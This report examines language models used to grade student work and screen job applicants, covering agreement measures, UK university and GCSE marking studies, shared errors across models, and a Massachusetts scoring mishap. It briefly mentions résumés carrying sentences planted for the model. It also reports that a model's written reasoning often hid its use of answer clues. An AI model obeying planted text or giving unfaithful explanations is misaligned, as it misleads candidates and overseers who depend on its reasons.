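# Language models that grade students and screen job applicants: the risks, and the case for human and symbolic checks

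## What it means to let a language model grade or screen people

Grading gives a mark to a person's work. Screening sorts applicants into those who go forward and those who do not. Teachers, examiners and recruiters have always done both by reading. In the past few years many of them have passed some of the reading to large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A model grader is a language model that gives a mark, score or ranking to a person's work or application. If it makes a poor comment on a practice essay, the pupil loses little. A school-leaving grade or a job rejection is a high-stakes decision, one that affects a person's qualification, progress or job and is hard to undo. (Lawmakers have their own definitions of high-risk use, and these do not all match.)

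### From the work to the mark

Suppose a history teacher wants a language model to mark thirty essays. For each essay, she or her software puts together a single text containing an instruction such as "mark this essay out of 20", the rubric (the written criteria for the marks), the essay and sometimes, as examples, a few essays she has already marked. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. An ordinary program then finds the mark in the answer and stores it.

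Screening works the same way as grading, but with a job description and a list of requirements in place of the rubric, and a résumé or an interview transcript in place of the essay. The output may be a score, a yes or no, or a ranking. The software can build a ranking by scoring each applicant separately or by having the model compare applicants with one another. If the output is a score, the model does not set the cut-off that determines who gets an interview, so someone still has to choose it.

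A language model receives a rubric only as text. In *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper for Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, Williamson points out that telling a model to apply a mark scheme does not build the scheme into the model. A rubric in a prompt makes some results more likely but does not force them as a spreadsheet formula would. The model also receives the candidate's words the same way it receives the teacher's instructions, so an applicant can plant a sentence in a résumé that is meant for the model rather than the employer. The same essay may also get 14 on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, because outputs can vary, Williamson notes, even at the setting that should make them repeatable.

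Most candidates in England's high-stakes exams still write by hand, so a program has to turn the scanned script into text before any model can mark it. If that program is itself a language model, it may replace a candidate's misspelling with the correct word before marking starts.

### Older scoring engines

Computers marked essays long before language models existed. In the 1960s, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade predicted teachers' marks from surface measurements such as length. Later engines scored essays in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and in TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Many researchers still test new systems on a collection of 17,043 student essays from a 2012 competition, which covers eight questions and includes expert marks, according to Fredrick Eneye, Ijezue and colleagues (2025) in *Advances in Auto-Grading with Large Language Models*,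 a survey of 30 studies. The transformer, a design that made language models much more efficient to train, followed in 2017, then GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Morley and Walland (2025) in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*.

To build a classical scoring engine, engineers collected answers to a question, had people mark them, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the human mark from features of the text such as vocabulary or sentence length. Each engine usually worked for only one question. An expert could work out how much each feature counted, and the same answer always got the same mark. A general-purpose language model needs no marked answers, so a user can write a new prompt and start on a new question the same afternoon. This matters a good deal for exams like England's, whose questions are almost never tried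 out in advance or reused, which leaves an engine no marked answers to learn from.

The sources of bias differ too. An engine trained on human marks can pick up the markers' prejudices. A general model can absorb biases from its training text, which is enormous and mostly undisclosed. A hybrid, such as a language model trained further ("fine-tuned") on marked answers, can inherit bias from both sources. "AI marking" in a news story or a contract may refer to any of these systems.

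### Reliability, validity and a measure of agreement

Reliability is how consistently repeated marking of the same work gives the same mark. Validity is how well a mark measures what the examiners want it to measure. A program that awards a history essay one mark per hundred words is perfectly reliable, but it is a poor measure of historical understanding. Pupils who find out how it works will pad their essays.

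Such a program could still agree with human markers fairly well. In a 2024 study by Kundu and Barbosa, summarised by Fredrick Eneye and colleagues, human marks for essays had a correlation of 0.74 with the essays' length, where 1 is a perfect match. Studies of model graders most often report agreement with human marks, but agreement alone cannot establish validity. Two markers can reach the same mark for different reasons, as Morley and Walland observe. They can also both be wrong. A shared error is a mistake that several graders make on the same piece of work, so their agreement does not reveal it.

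Agreement is worth measuring all the same. The simplest measure, the percentage of identical marks, treats a miss of one mark like a miss of ten and gives credit for lucky matches. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, deals with both problems:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of points on the scale. Oᵢⱼ is the number of pieces of work to which the first marker gave i and the second gave j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance if each marker gave the same set of marks in random order. It equals the first marker's total of i's times the second marker's total of j's, divided by the number of pieces. The weight w grows with the square of the difference between the two marks. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

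Take ten essays on a scale from 1 to 3, a teacher and two graders.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grader A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Grader B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The divisor (k − 1)² is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves plain squared differences. Grader A misses six essays by one mark each, so the observed total is 6. The teacher gave three 1s, four 2s and three 3s, while A gave four 1s, two 2s and four 3s. By chance, we would expect 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2 essays to get a 1 from the teacher and a 3 from A, and each of these adds 2² = 4 to the chance total. Adding up all nine combinations this way gives a chance total of 14. A's QWK is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57.

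Grader B gives everyone the middle mark. Like A, B misses six essays by one mark each, so the two graders have the same percentage of identical marks and the same average error. But B's marks are all the same, so shuffling them changes nothing. B's chance total is therefore 6, the same as the observed total, and QWK is 1 − 6/6 = 0. B's marks give no information about which essays are better. GPT-4 showed a similar tendency in some of the humanities studies that Fredrick Eneye and colleagues review, favouring middle-range grades where human markers used the extremes.

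A single large disagreement lowers QWK a lot. If A had given the first essay a 3 instead of a 1, the observed total would rise from 6 to 10 while the chance total stayed at 14, and QWK would drop to 0.29.

QWK has no universal threshold for acceptable agreement. Williamson cites guidance from the American testing organisation ETS that the threshold should depend on the design of the assessment and the use of the scores. QWK also depends on how widely the marks spread, so values from different exams are hard to compare. It can be high across all candidates even when marks are consistently low for one group of them.

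### What people can check and what fixed rules can check

In human review, a person examines a case before or after the model grader produces its output and has the power to change the result. Without it, the model is the sole marker. A human reviewer can understand an answer, recognise a correct point in an unexpected form, and explain the result to the candidate. But if a model takes half a mark off one group's essays on average, nobody will notice by reading scripts one at a time. Detecting such a small difference between groups takes statistics over many candidates.

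The value of human review depends on where it comes in the process. If a reviewer checks every mark after seeing the model's, the institution saves no marking time and the reviewer's judgement shifts towards the model's mark. Having a person and a model mark separately, then reviewing large differences, avoids this influence, but a person still has to mark everything. Spot checks take little time, but they leave a question that Williamson raises without settling: if a reviewer finds a wrong mark and nobody can explain it, must people re-mark every script?

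People are worse at checking work than their skill at doing it would suggest, particularly when most of it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, can reduce human review to a formality. Legal scholarship that Williamson cites treats the AI as the decision-maker in that case, even if the organisation formally assigns the decision to a person.

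A symbolic check is a test that a computer runs by fixed rules, with the same result every time. Programming courses have long used unit tests, small programs that run submitted code on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. If the task is to sort a list, a test might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the code returns 1, 2, 3. In mathematics, an algebra system can confirm that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1, and a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof. Where such checks apply, they can supply ground truth, a known correct answer that anyone can use to test a human or model grader.

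Symbolic checks cover only what someone wrote into the rules. The sorting test above passes a program that ignores its input and prints 1, 2, 3, and it does not check whether the code is readable. No fixed rule determines whether an essay on the causes of the First World War is persuasive, or whether an applicant would be good with customers. Even simple rules depend on an earlier human judgement. Williamson gives the example of a question whose answer is "oxygen". The examiners must decide beforehand which misspellings earn the mark and whether the chemical symbol does, and the program then applies their decision to everybody. An employer's automatic rejection of applicants without a driving licence is just as repeatable, but its fairness depends on whether the requirement is fair.

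### The case for model graders and the case for caution

The most obvious reason to use language models for grading and screening is that they save time. In a 2024 study by Henkel and colleagues, also covered in the survey by Fredrick Eneye and colleagues, GPT-4 marked 1,710 short answers by schoolchildren in about two hours, while people took eleven. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), from Britain's Institute of Student Employers, found that 94% of employers credited AI with greater speed and efficiency. Only 25% thought AI was cheaper than people for equivalent tasks, up from 10% a year earlier.

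The other reason is that human markers are not very reliable. They tire, and some are stricter than others. For the essay collection from the 2012 competition, one study put the human benchmark at a QWK of about 0.66, not far above Grader A's. In England's high-stakes exams, most scripts get a single marker because there isn't enough time or money for two, so a grade depends partly on who marks the script.

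A language model does not tire, but it can still give the same work different grades. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra, in another of the surveyed studies from 2024, found that 68.7% of GPT-4's grades stayed the same over repeated runs. Providers also sometimes update models without announcing it. An exam board can make grades more reliable by insisting on a fixed version and averaging several runs, but this does not make them more valid.

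When one model grades every candidate, its habits affect all of them, whereas forty human examiners have different habits and make different mistakes. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton's observation that the public forgives random error in exams more readily than bias, since random error is at least impartial. On that view, replacing many erratic markers with one consistent but biased model could leave candidates worse off even if the average error fell. In hiring, the problem can extend across companies because several products may run on the same underlying model, so an applicant it underrates at one firm may also be underrated at the next.

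When a candidate appeals a mark, an examiner can point to a line in the script and the criterion it fails, and a supervisor can question the examiner about it. A model can also give reasons, but these are more generated text and need not match the process that produced the mark. Morley and Walland describe an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic put clues to the answers in their prompts. On one set of questions, the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of the clue only about 30% of the time. That model dates from early 2025, but candidates still face the problem that a second run on appeal may yield a different mark with an equally fluent justification.

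One reply is that an examiner's brain is also a black box. Morley and Walland concede this, but argue that others have grounds to trust examiners' explanations because examiners train together, align their marking to a common standard and answer to team leaders. This is a good argument for a well-run exam board, the setting they assume (their publisher, Cambridge University Press & Assessment, runs exams itself). It is much weaker for a recruiter who skims two hundred résumés alone, with no common standard or team leader. Human screening in hiring may be poor enough that a mediocre model improves on it, but we need experiments to find out whether it does.

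### How widely schools and employers use them

Good figures on use are scarce, and the surveys mostly cover "AI" without separating language models from other software. Across the education systems in the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, about one teacher in three had used AI for work, from fewer than 20% in France and Japan to around 75% in Singapore. A quarter of those who had used AI did so to assess or mark students' work, which is roughly one in twelve of all teachers.

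American teachers now use AI more, but seldom for grading. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) questioned a representative sample of 545 schoolteachers in April and May 2026. About 62% had used AI in their work, but only 15% of those, or about 9% of all teachers, had used it for grading or written feedback. The share who let it set a mark must be smaller still. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers, 58% of whom received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

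The practice is more common among employers, at least in large firms. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, found in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% used it somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. These figures call for some caution because SHRM did not weight the answers, gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, and counts interview scheduling and job advertisements as recruiting, along with reading résumés.

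British graduate employers still leave most judgement to people. In the ISE survey, humans alone ran at least 94% of in-person interviews, group tasks and similar exercises, while AI alone ran 15% of game-based assessments and 8% of other psychometric tests. Preset rules fully automated 57% of numerical reasoning tests, but ISE counts these separately from AI. Most of the employers (62%) expect to use AI in recruitment in future. American evidence makes it doubtful that they will know how well it works, since 56% of SHRM's respondents said that their organisations do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

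## Undergraduate essays marked by three models at three UK universities

In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested model graders on 761 pieces of undergraduate psychology work that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham had already marked. All of it counted towards students' degrees. Students submitted the work between 2022 and 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's account of the project. Cambridge contributed exam essays, and the other two universities contributed coursework, including essays, research reports and case studies. Average length ranged from about 1,300 words at Cambridge to 1,700 at Manchester Met.

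British universities mark out of 100, and 70 or above is a First, the top degree class. Marks in the 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a Third. Anything below 40 is a fail. Staff at these three universities may give only certain marks. In the 60s, for example, they can give 62, 65 or 68.

In March 2026 the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash mark every assignment. Google's usage limits prevented them from using its larger models. The prompts contained no marked examples, and the researchers submitted each assignment in a separate request, much as a lecturer might paste it into a new chat.

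The researchers set aside 153 assignments to test 27 versions of the prompt on each model. For each model, they then chose the version with the smallest errors and measured its accuracy on the other 608 assignments. Testing on separate assignments matters because the best of 27 prompts does well partly by luck, which would not be repeated on new assignments.

### Agreement at the three universities

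| University | Assignments tested | Best QWK | Best rank correlation | Same degree class as staff | Average error (marks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 0.679 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 0.481 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Met | 364 | 0.345 | 0.433 | 35% | 8.3 |

The last two columns describe a weighted average of the three models' marks. Averages gave the highest QWK at each university, but their lead over the best single model was too small to distinguish from chance. No single model had the highest QWK at all three universities. GPT-5.4 ranked first of the three at Cambridge and last at Manchester Met and Nottingham.

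For comparison, Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of a British psychology degree, in which first and second markers' marks on compulsory courses had correlations between 0.47 and 0.93. These figures are not directly comparable with QWK, which is also affected by differences in strictness. A marker who gives every essay exactly ten marks fewer than a colleague has a perfect correlation with that colleague but a lower QWK. The rank correlations in the table are a fairer comparison. On that measure, the models were within the human range at Cambridge, at its lower edge at Nottingham, and below it at Manchester Met. But the human range is very wide, its lower end is poor marking by any standard, and it comes from other essays. Each assignment in the new study has only one official mark, so nobody knows how closely two lecturers would have agreed on it.

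The models' average error was 3.1 marks higher at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, and the universities' different mixes of degree classes accounted for only 0.4 of those marks. Over half of the Cambridge essays received marks in the 60s, where the models were most accurate, so Corsi and colleagues calculated how much of the gap would remain if both universities had the same mix. Even among assignments that staff had placed in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

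The type of assignment did not explain the gap either. The remaining explanations are differences in the questions, the students' writing or the staff's marking, and the data cannot separate them. If lecturers at Manchester Met agree less with one another, any grader will agree less with them. Whatever the cause, a university cannot assume that a model that performed well elsewhere will perform well on its own students' work.

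### Marks pulled towards the middle

All three models gave too many middling marks. Their marks were on average 11.6 too high where staff had given less than 50, and 11.9 too low where staff had given a First, which is enough to turn a 75 into an upper second. The errors were smaller in between, at 2.9 too high for work staff had marked in the 50s, 1.7 too low for work from 60 to 64, and 3.9 too low for work from 65 to 69. When staff marked two assignments ten marks apart, the models typically marked them only 2.5 to 3 apart.

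A second human marker would also show some of this pattern. Some essays get a very high mark partly because the first marker was generous, and a second marker will tend to put them lower. Suppose two lecturers are equally strict, use the same spread of marks and have a correlation of 0.47, the bottom of the published range. If the first puts a group of essays ten marks above average, the second will put them 4.7 above on average. The models' 2.5 to 3 is well below that, so inconsistent human marking can explain part of the compression but probably not all.

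Another British study found the same thing. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays against seven criteria. Their statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that human markers gave 50, and about 67 to one they gave 80. The compression is much worse than in the psychology essays, though the models were older and the researchers deliberately picked essays from across the range of marks.

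Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), an August news story, reports on the bioscience study, though it is easy to mistake for a report on the psychology essays. The headline is right about Kay and colleagues' essays, for which seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt gave a higher average mark than staff did. It does not hold in general, since all three of Corsi and colleagues' models marked lower than staff on average at every university. The 40-mark gap that the story mentions was on a single criterion, the organisation of one essay, and the largest gap in an overall mark was 24.

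Corsi and colleagues tried to correct the compression with simple arithmetic. On the 153 assignments set aside for tuning, Claude's marks were 3.9 too low on average. Adding 3.9 to all its marks in the main test cut its average error from 7.39 marks to 6.71 and raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.459. The researchers then also stretched the marks away from their average until they were as spread out as the staff's. This raised Claude's QWK again, to 0.491, but increased its average error to 7.58, which is worse than with no correction.

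For example, if a model whose average mark is 61 gives 59 and 63 to two equally good essays, doubling every mark's distance from the average changes them to 57 and 65, so an unjustified gap of four marks becomes eight. Stretching the marks this way raises the excellent essays that the model had placed a little above average, but also the ordinary essays that it had overrated. The order of the essays stays the same. QWK improved anyway because it is higher when the marks have a realistic spread, so an exam board that looked only at QWK would think the stretched marks were better.

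Another option is to have models compare pieces of writing instead of marking them. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon describe a system in which a model picks the better of two pieces of children's writing, and software builds a scale from many such choices. They report that the models agreed with human judges on 82–83% of pairs, while two human judges agreed on about 85%. Christodoulou and Wheadon work for No More Marking, the company that offers the system, and the figures come from its own data. The method avoids the problem of models giving every essay a mark near 60, but it doesn't help when a model puts essays in the wrong order. The rank correlations at Manchester Met and Nottingham suggest that this happens a lot with undergraduate work.

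### What the rubric and the prompt changed

The 27 prompts combined three choices, each with three options. A prompt could contain no rubric, a short description of each degree class, or the university's full rubric. It could omit the usual distribution of marks, give the share of earlier work in each class, or give these shares with a warning that language models tend to crowd their marks into the middle. The model had to give a mark straight away, assess each criterion first, or choose a degree class and then a mark within it.

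Corsi and colleagues compared the prompts by root-mean-square error, a kind of average error in marks that gives extra weight to large misses. Depending on the prompt, it ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 for Gemini, from 10.5 to 11.7 for Claude, and only from 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT-5.4.

The full rubric made no real difference to the accuracy of Claude or GPT-5.4, and it added 1.26 marks to Gemini's average error. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini had no rubric, and the best one for GPT-5.4 had the short version. This is awkward for universities, which publish rubrics so that students know what earns marks. Kay and colleagues suggest that rubrics often separate the top levels with words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced markers have learned to apply but which give a model little information. They did not test this, and a more precise rubric might work better.

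Information about earlier marks cut the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a mark each. It did not make GPT-5.4 more accurate, and it lowered that model's marks, which were already too low, by 0.9 on average. A model told that 9% of earlier marks were Firsts may also award too few in an unusually strong year. The warning about middling marks did not improve any model and made Claude slightly worse.

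The best prompt at one university was often not the best at another. Gemini's best prompt overall ranked only 18th of 27 prompts at Cambridge. Some of this is probably chance, because the Cambridge ranking is based on just 27 essays. But a department that tests prompts on a few dozen old essays may well also choose one that did best by chance.

These prompts included no marked essays as examples. Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT human marks to learn from in two of their four set-ups, and in one of those they also included the marker's feedback. The improvement was modest and inconsistent, and the marks still fell within a narrow range. Neither study trained a model further on a university's own marked essays, which could give different results.

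### Length, vocabulary and sentence structure

To find out what the marks depended on, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as length, vocabulary variety, sentence complexity and number of spelling mistakes. Staff marks correlated reliably with five of these features, and the models' average marks with 20. They then condensed the features into six combined measures. Together with the student's university, these measures accounted for 11.1% of the variation in staff marks and 38.5% of the variation in the models' average marks. For individual models, the share was between 32% and 36.5%.

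One step up on the combined measure of length and information was worth 0.98 marks from lecturers and 0.84 from the models, so the figures do not show that the models reward length more. This similar-sized effect explains more of the variation in the models' marks because those marks vary much less overall, and because lecturers' random inconsistencies lower the share of variation in their marks that any feature can explain.

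The models and staff differed more clearly on sentence complexity. One step up on that measure was associated with 0.34 more marks from the models and 0.01 more from staff, although the estimate for staff is imprecise. The study does not establish why the models' marks followed such features. Perhaps polished prose and good arguments usually occur together in the models' training text, so polish serves as a proxy for good argument. The effect could lower the marks of students who write in a second language or whose schools taught a plainer style. Students who learn about it could also gain marks by writing longer sentences.

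### When several models make the same mistake

Universities often ask a second person to check a mark. A second model could check a model's marks in the same way, but this works well only if the two models make different mistakes. Corsi and colleagues found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. All three marks were below the staff mark on 43.3% of assignments and above it on 20.1%.

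Random variation between runs was not the cause. When the researchers had each model mark 165 assignments five times, Gemini gave the same degree class every time for 99.4% of them, Claude for 98.2% and GPT-5.4 for 86.7%. The researchers suggest that a model that always gives the same essay the same mark could help a university notice when its own staff become stricter or more lenient over the years, without deciding any student's grade.

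Part of the 63.4% may come from errors in the staff's marks. If a lecturer marks a good essay too low and all three models mark it correctly, the models will appear to have made the same mistake. With only one human mark per assignment, there is no way to tell whether the lecturer or the models were wrong. The compression is harder to attribute to staff error, because it appears with all three models at all three universities.

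A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two graders decide whether students pass, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If *p* is the error rate and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong on the same student is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the result is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their correlation is 0.75, the result is 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.09, or 7.75%.

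| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 87.75% |
| They disagree | 18% | 4.5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 7.75% |

Among 1,000 students, the first grader makes 100 wrong decisions. A second grader with independent errors disagrees with 90 of them, which a person can then review. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the second disagrees with only 22 or 23. The two graders also agree on 95.5% of students rather than 82%, so the less useful check looks more reassuring. Corsi and colleagues found similar correlations between pairs of models after allowing for the staff mark (0.74 to 0.78). They measured the size and direction of errors in marks, not whether decisions were right or wrong, so the example only illustrates the effect.

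Researchers who study panels of models usually express this as an effective number of judges, the number of independent judges that would give as much information. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on short questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, so the reference was much firmer than one lecturer's mark. On the main set of questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 2.6.

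The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of these questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best single model beat the majority vote. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested up to 32 models and still found only about two effective votes by a similar measure. Its questions came from the same collection as Kohli's, so the two results are not fully independent evidence.

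A panel of accurate models can add little to a single one, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers in a standard test set. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small, weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Even so, the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5%) than that of the three strong models alone (93.3%), so the added variety did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

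None of these panels marked essays, but their results fit those of Corsi and colleagues, who found that the average of three models was about as accurate as the best single model. Averaging is still useful to a university that does not know which model is best for its own assignments, because it protects the university from picking the worst.

Neither the models' stated confidence nor disagreement between them is a good guide to which essays a university should send to a human marker. Each model gave nearly the same confidence rating to everything, and GPT-5.4's ratings were slightly higher where its errors were larger. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report from the same project on the same essays, found that all three models agreed on the degree class of 56% of submissions. People would therefore have to re-mark nearly half of the work, and the remaining marks would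 still be unreliable, because the models agreed with one another most at Manchester Met, where they agreed with staff least.

### A GCSE benchmark with the opposite result

Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*. Pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take GCSE exams at about 16. The benchmark contains 32,534 answers to 328 mock exam questions in English language, mathematics, biology, chemistry and physics, and about 15% of them include handwriting. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The models received the question, the mark scheme and the answer with a one-line instruction, and ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

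| Subject | Best model | QWK between model and examiners | QWK between the two examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The three researchers have a commercial interest in this result. All of them work for Medly AI, whose AI tutor helps pupils prepare for exams, and Samra and Jung founded the company. Medly raised $8 million in August 2026, two months after the benchmark came out, according to Tech.eu's *Medly AI raises $8M to bring AI-powered tutoring to more students* (2026). The questions come from Medly's own mock exams, and the company has released only part of the data. An independent replication would therefore be useful, but the method still deserves to be considered on its merits.

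The main comparison is reasonable because Fox and colleagues calculated the model's QWK with each examiner separately and took the mean of the two figures. They used the examiners' "consensus" only to measure how harsh or lenient the models were on English essays. The paper's summary refers to agreement with the consensus, which would have made the comparison unfair. Averaging two examiners' marks removes some of their random error, so it is easier for a model to agree with the average than for the examiners to agree with each other.

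A model can agree with each examiner more closely than the examiners agree with each other and still be far from perfect. Suppose that each examiner gives the right mark plus some random error, and that the correlation between the two examiners is 0.65. A marker who always gave the right mark would then have a correlation of √0.65, or about 0.81, with each examiner. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.75 in English lies between 0.65 and 0.81, as we would expect from a marker that is more consistent than a single examiner but still makes mistakes. These correlations would not reveal an error that the model and the examiners share, such as giving too much credit for long answers.

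The individual figures are also less reliable than the size of the benchmark suggests. English has only eight questions and 899 answers. Fox and colleagues picked the best model for each subject using the same answers they used to score it, which slightly inflates its score, and in mathematics the lead is barely distinguishable from zero. But most of the models they tested marked about as consistently as a second examiner in mathematics and the sciences, so the general finding does not depend on the best models.

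Models did well on the GCSE answers and much worse on university work. Newer models are not a convincing explanation for the difference, because GPT-5.5 came soon after GPT-5.4, and small, cheap models did about as well as large ones on the GCSE answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, beat the larger Claude Opus 4.8 in English.

The difference between the tasks is a more plausible explanation. Many GCSE answers are short, and the mark scheme lists what earns each mark. For a question about the highest common factor of 84 and 126, it gives one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, 42. A university rubric covers every essay in a subject and uses broad criteria such as critical analysis and originality. The specific mark schemes probably explain much of the high agreement in mathematics. They do not explain why the best model had its largest lead over the examiners in English, where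 pupils wrote stories and descriptions and the mark scheme relied on general descriptions of quality. The English results cover only eight questions, though, so they are weak evidence that models can judge extended writing in general.

Medly also sampled pupils from the full range of attainment, whereas universities select their students. The wider spread of marks could raise all the GCSE agreement figures, including the examiners' agreement with each other, so it cannot explain why the models did better than the examiners. It also does not explain the differences between universities, since Manchester Met had the widest spread of marks but the lowest agreement.

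The two teams also calculated QWK differently. Fox and colleagues calculated it for each question and then averaged the results, giving more weight to questions with more marks. Corsi and colleagues pooled many different assignments at each university. If the staff on one course mark more generously than those on another, this lowers the models' pooled QWK, because the models had no information about individual courses.

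The largest difference may be in the human comparison. The two GCSE English examiners had a QWK of only 0.65 with each other, and the models at Cambridge reached 0.616 with a single lecturer. By the GCSE standard, the Cambridge result would look close to human marking, but the results at Nottingham and Manchester Met would still fall well short, unless lecturers there agree with one another much less than GCSE examiners do. To find out, two lecturers would have to mark the same essays independently, which neither Corsi and colleagues nor Kay and colleagues arranged.

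In the GCSE benchmark, Fox and colleagues report how harsh each model was on English essays overall, but not whether it marked the weakest pupils too high and the strongest too low. A QWK of 0.75 allows less of this compression than the 0.345 at Manchester Met, but does not rule it out. Compression would most harm pupils aiming for the top grades.

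## State school tests scored by machine in Massachusetts and Texas

The studies of undergraduate essays and GCSE answers compared language models' marks with those people had already given. Several American states go further by making a computer's score the official one for most essays in their yearly school tests. Most of their scoring engines are older, purpose-built systems, so these cases provide little evidence of how well language models mark. They provide better evidence of how a state finds out that a machine has scored some children's essays wrongly.

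### How a teacher found the Massachusetts error

On the Massachusetts tests, called MCAS, a computer gives each essay in grades 3 to 8 its first score and people read 10% as a check, according to the state education department (DESE) in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay. The department has been looking into automated scoring since 2018, partly to get results to schools faster, according to its *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019).

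The Massachusetts scoring system, which news stories called AI, was almost certainly Project Essay Grade, a descendant of Ellis Page's 1960s program, and not a language model. The evidence comes from the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report*, which covers a test whose answers the contractors score together with those from Massachusetts. The engine takes about 850 measurements of each essay, from word count and spelling errors to the smoothness of transitions. The developers aimed to train and test it on 2,000 human-scored answers per question.

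They held back about 300 of these answers per question for the test. The engine's QWK with human scores was between 0.79 and 0.94, about the same as between two human scorers. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini did far worse on undergraduate essays, but they were given no marked answers, and a child's essay on a short scale is probably easier to score. Testing the engine before the exam cannot reveal faults that occur during the exam.

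Massachusetts sends districts preliminary results in the summer and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed scores that did not match the pupils' essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-read three of the essays. She told Boston.com that one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6 (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*).

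After the state learned of the problem, its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The spread of scores in randomly chosen batches was also rechecked. By early August the department considered the matter resolved. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, had received wrong scores.

The department blamed a temporary technical issue, which could mean that the engine misread the essays or that correct scores got lost between the companies' computers. ClassCloud, a software vendor's newsletter, reports that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine had taken points off pupils who quoted the passage without quotation marks. Such a flaw in the scoring would not fit the department's explanation, but a vendor's newsletter is weak evidence.

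The department also said that the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. This cannot be an ordinary average if Massachusetts students, like those in Rhode Island, wrote at most two machine-scored essays each. The 1,400 essays would then have come from at least 700 students, or nearly five per district. Perhaps the department meant the typical district. For example, both of its figures would be roughly right if 120 districts had one or two affected students each and 25 large ones had about 50 each. Either way, the total of 1,400 essays is the figure to rely on.

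### The Texas engine and the rise in zeroes

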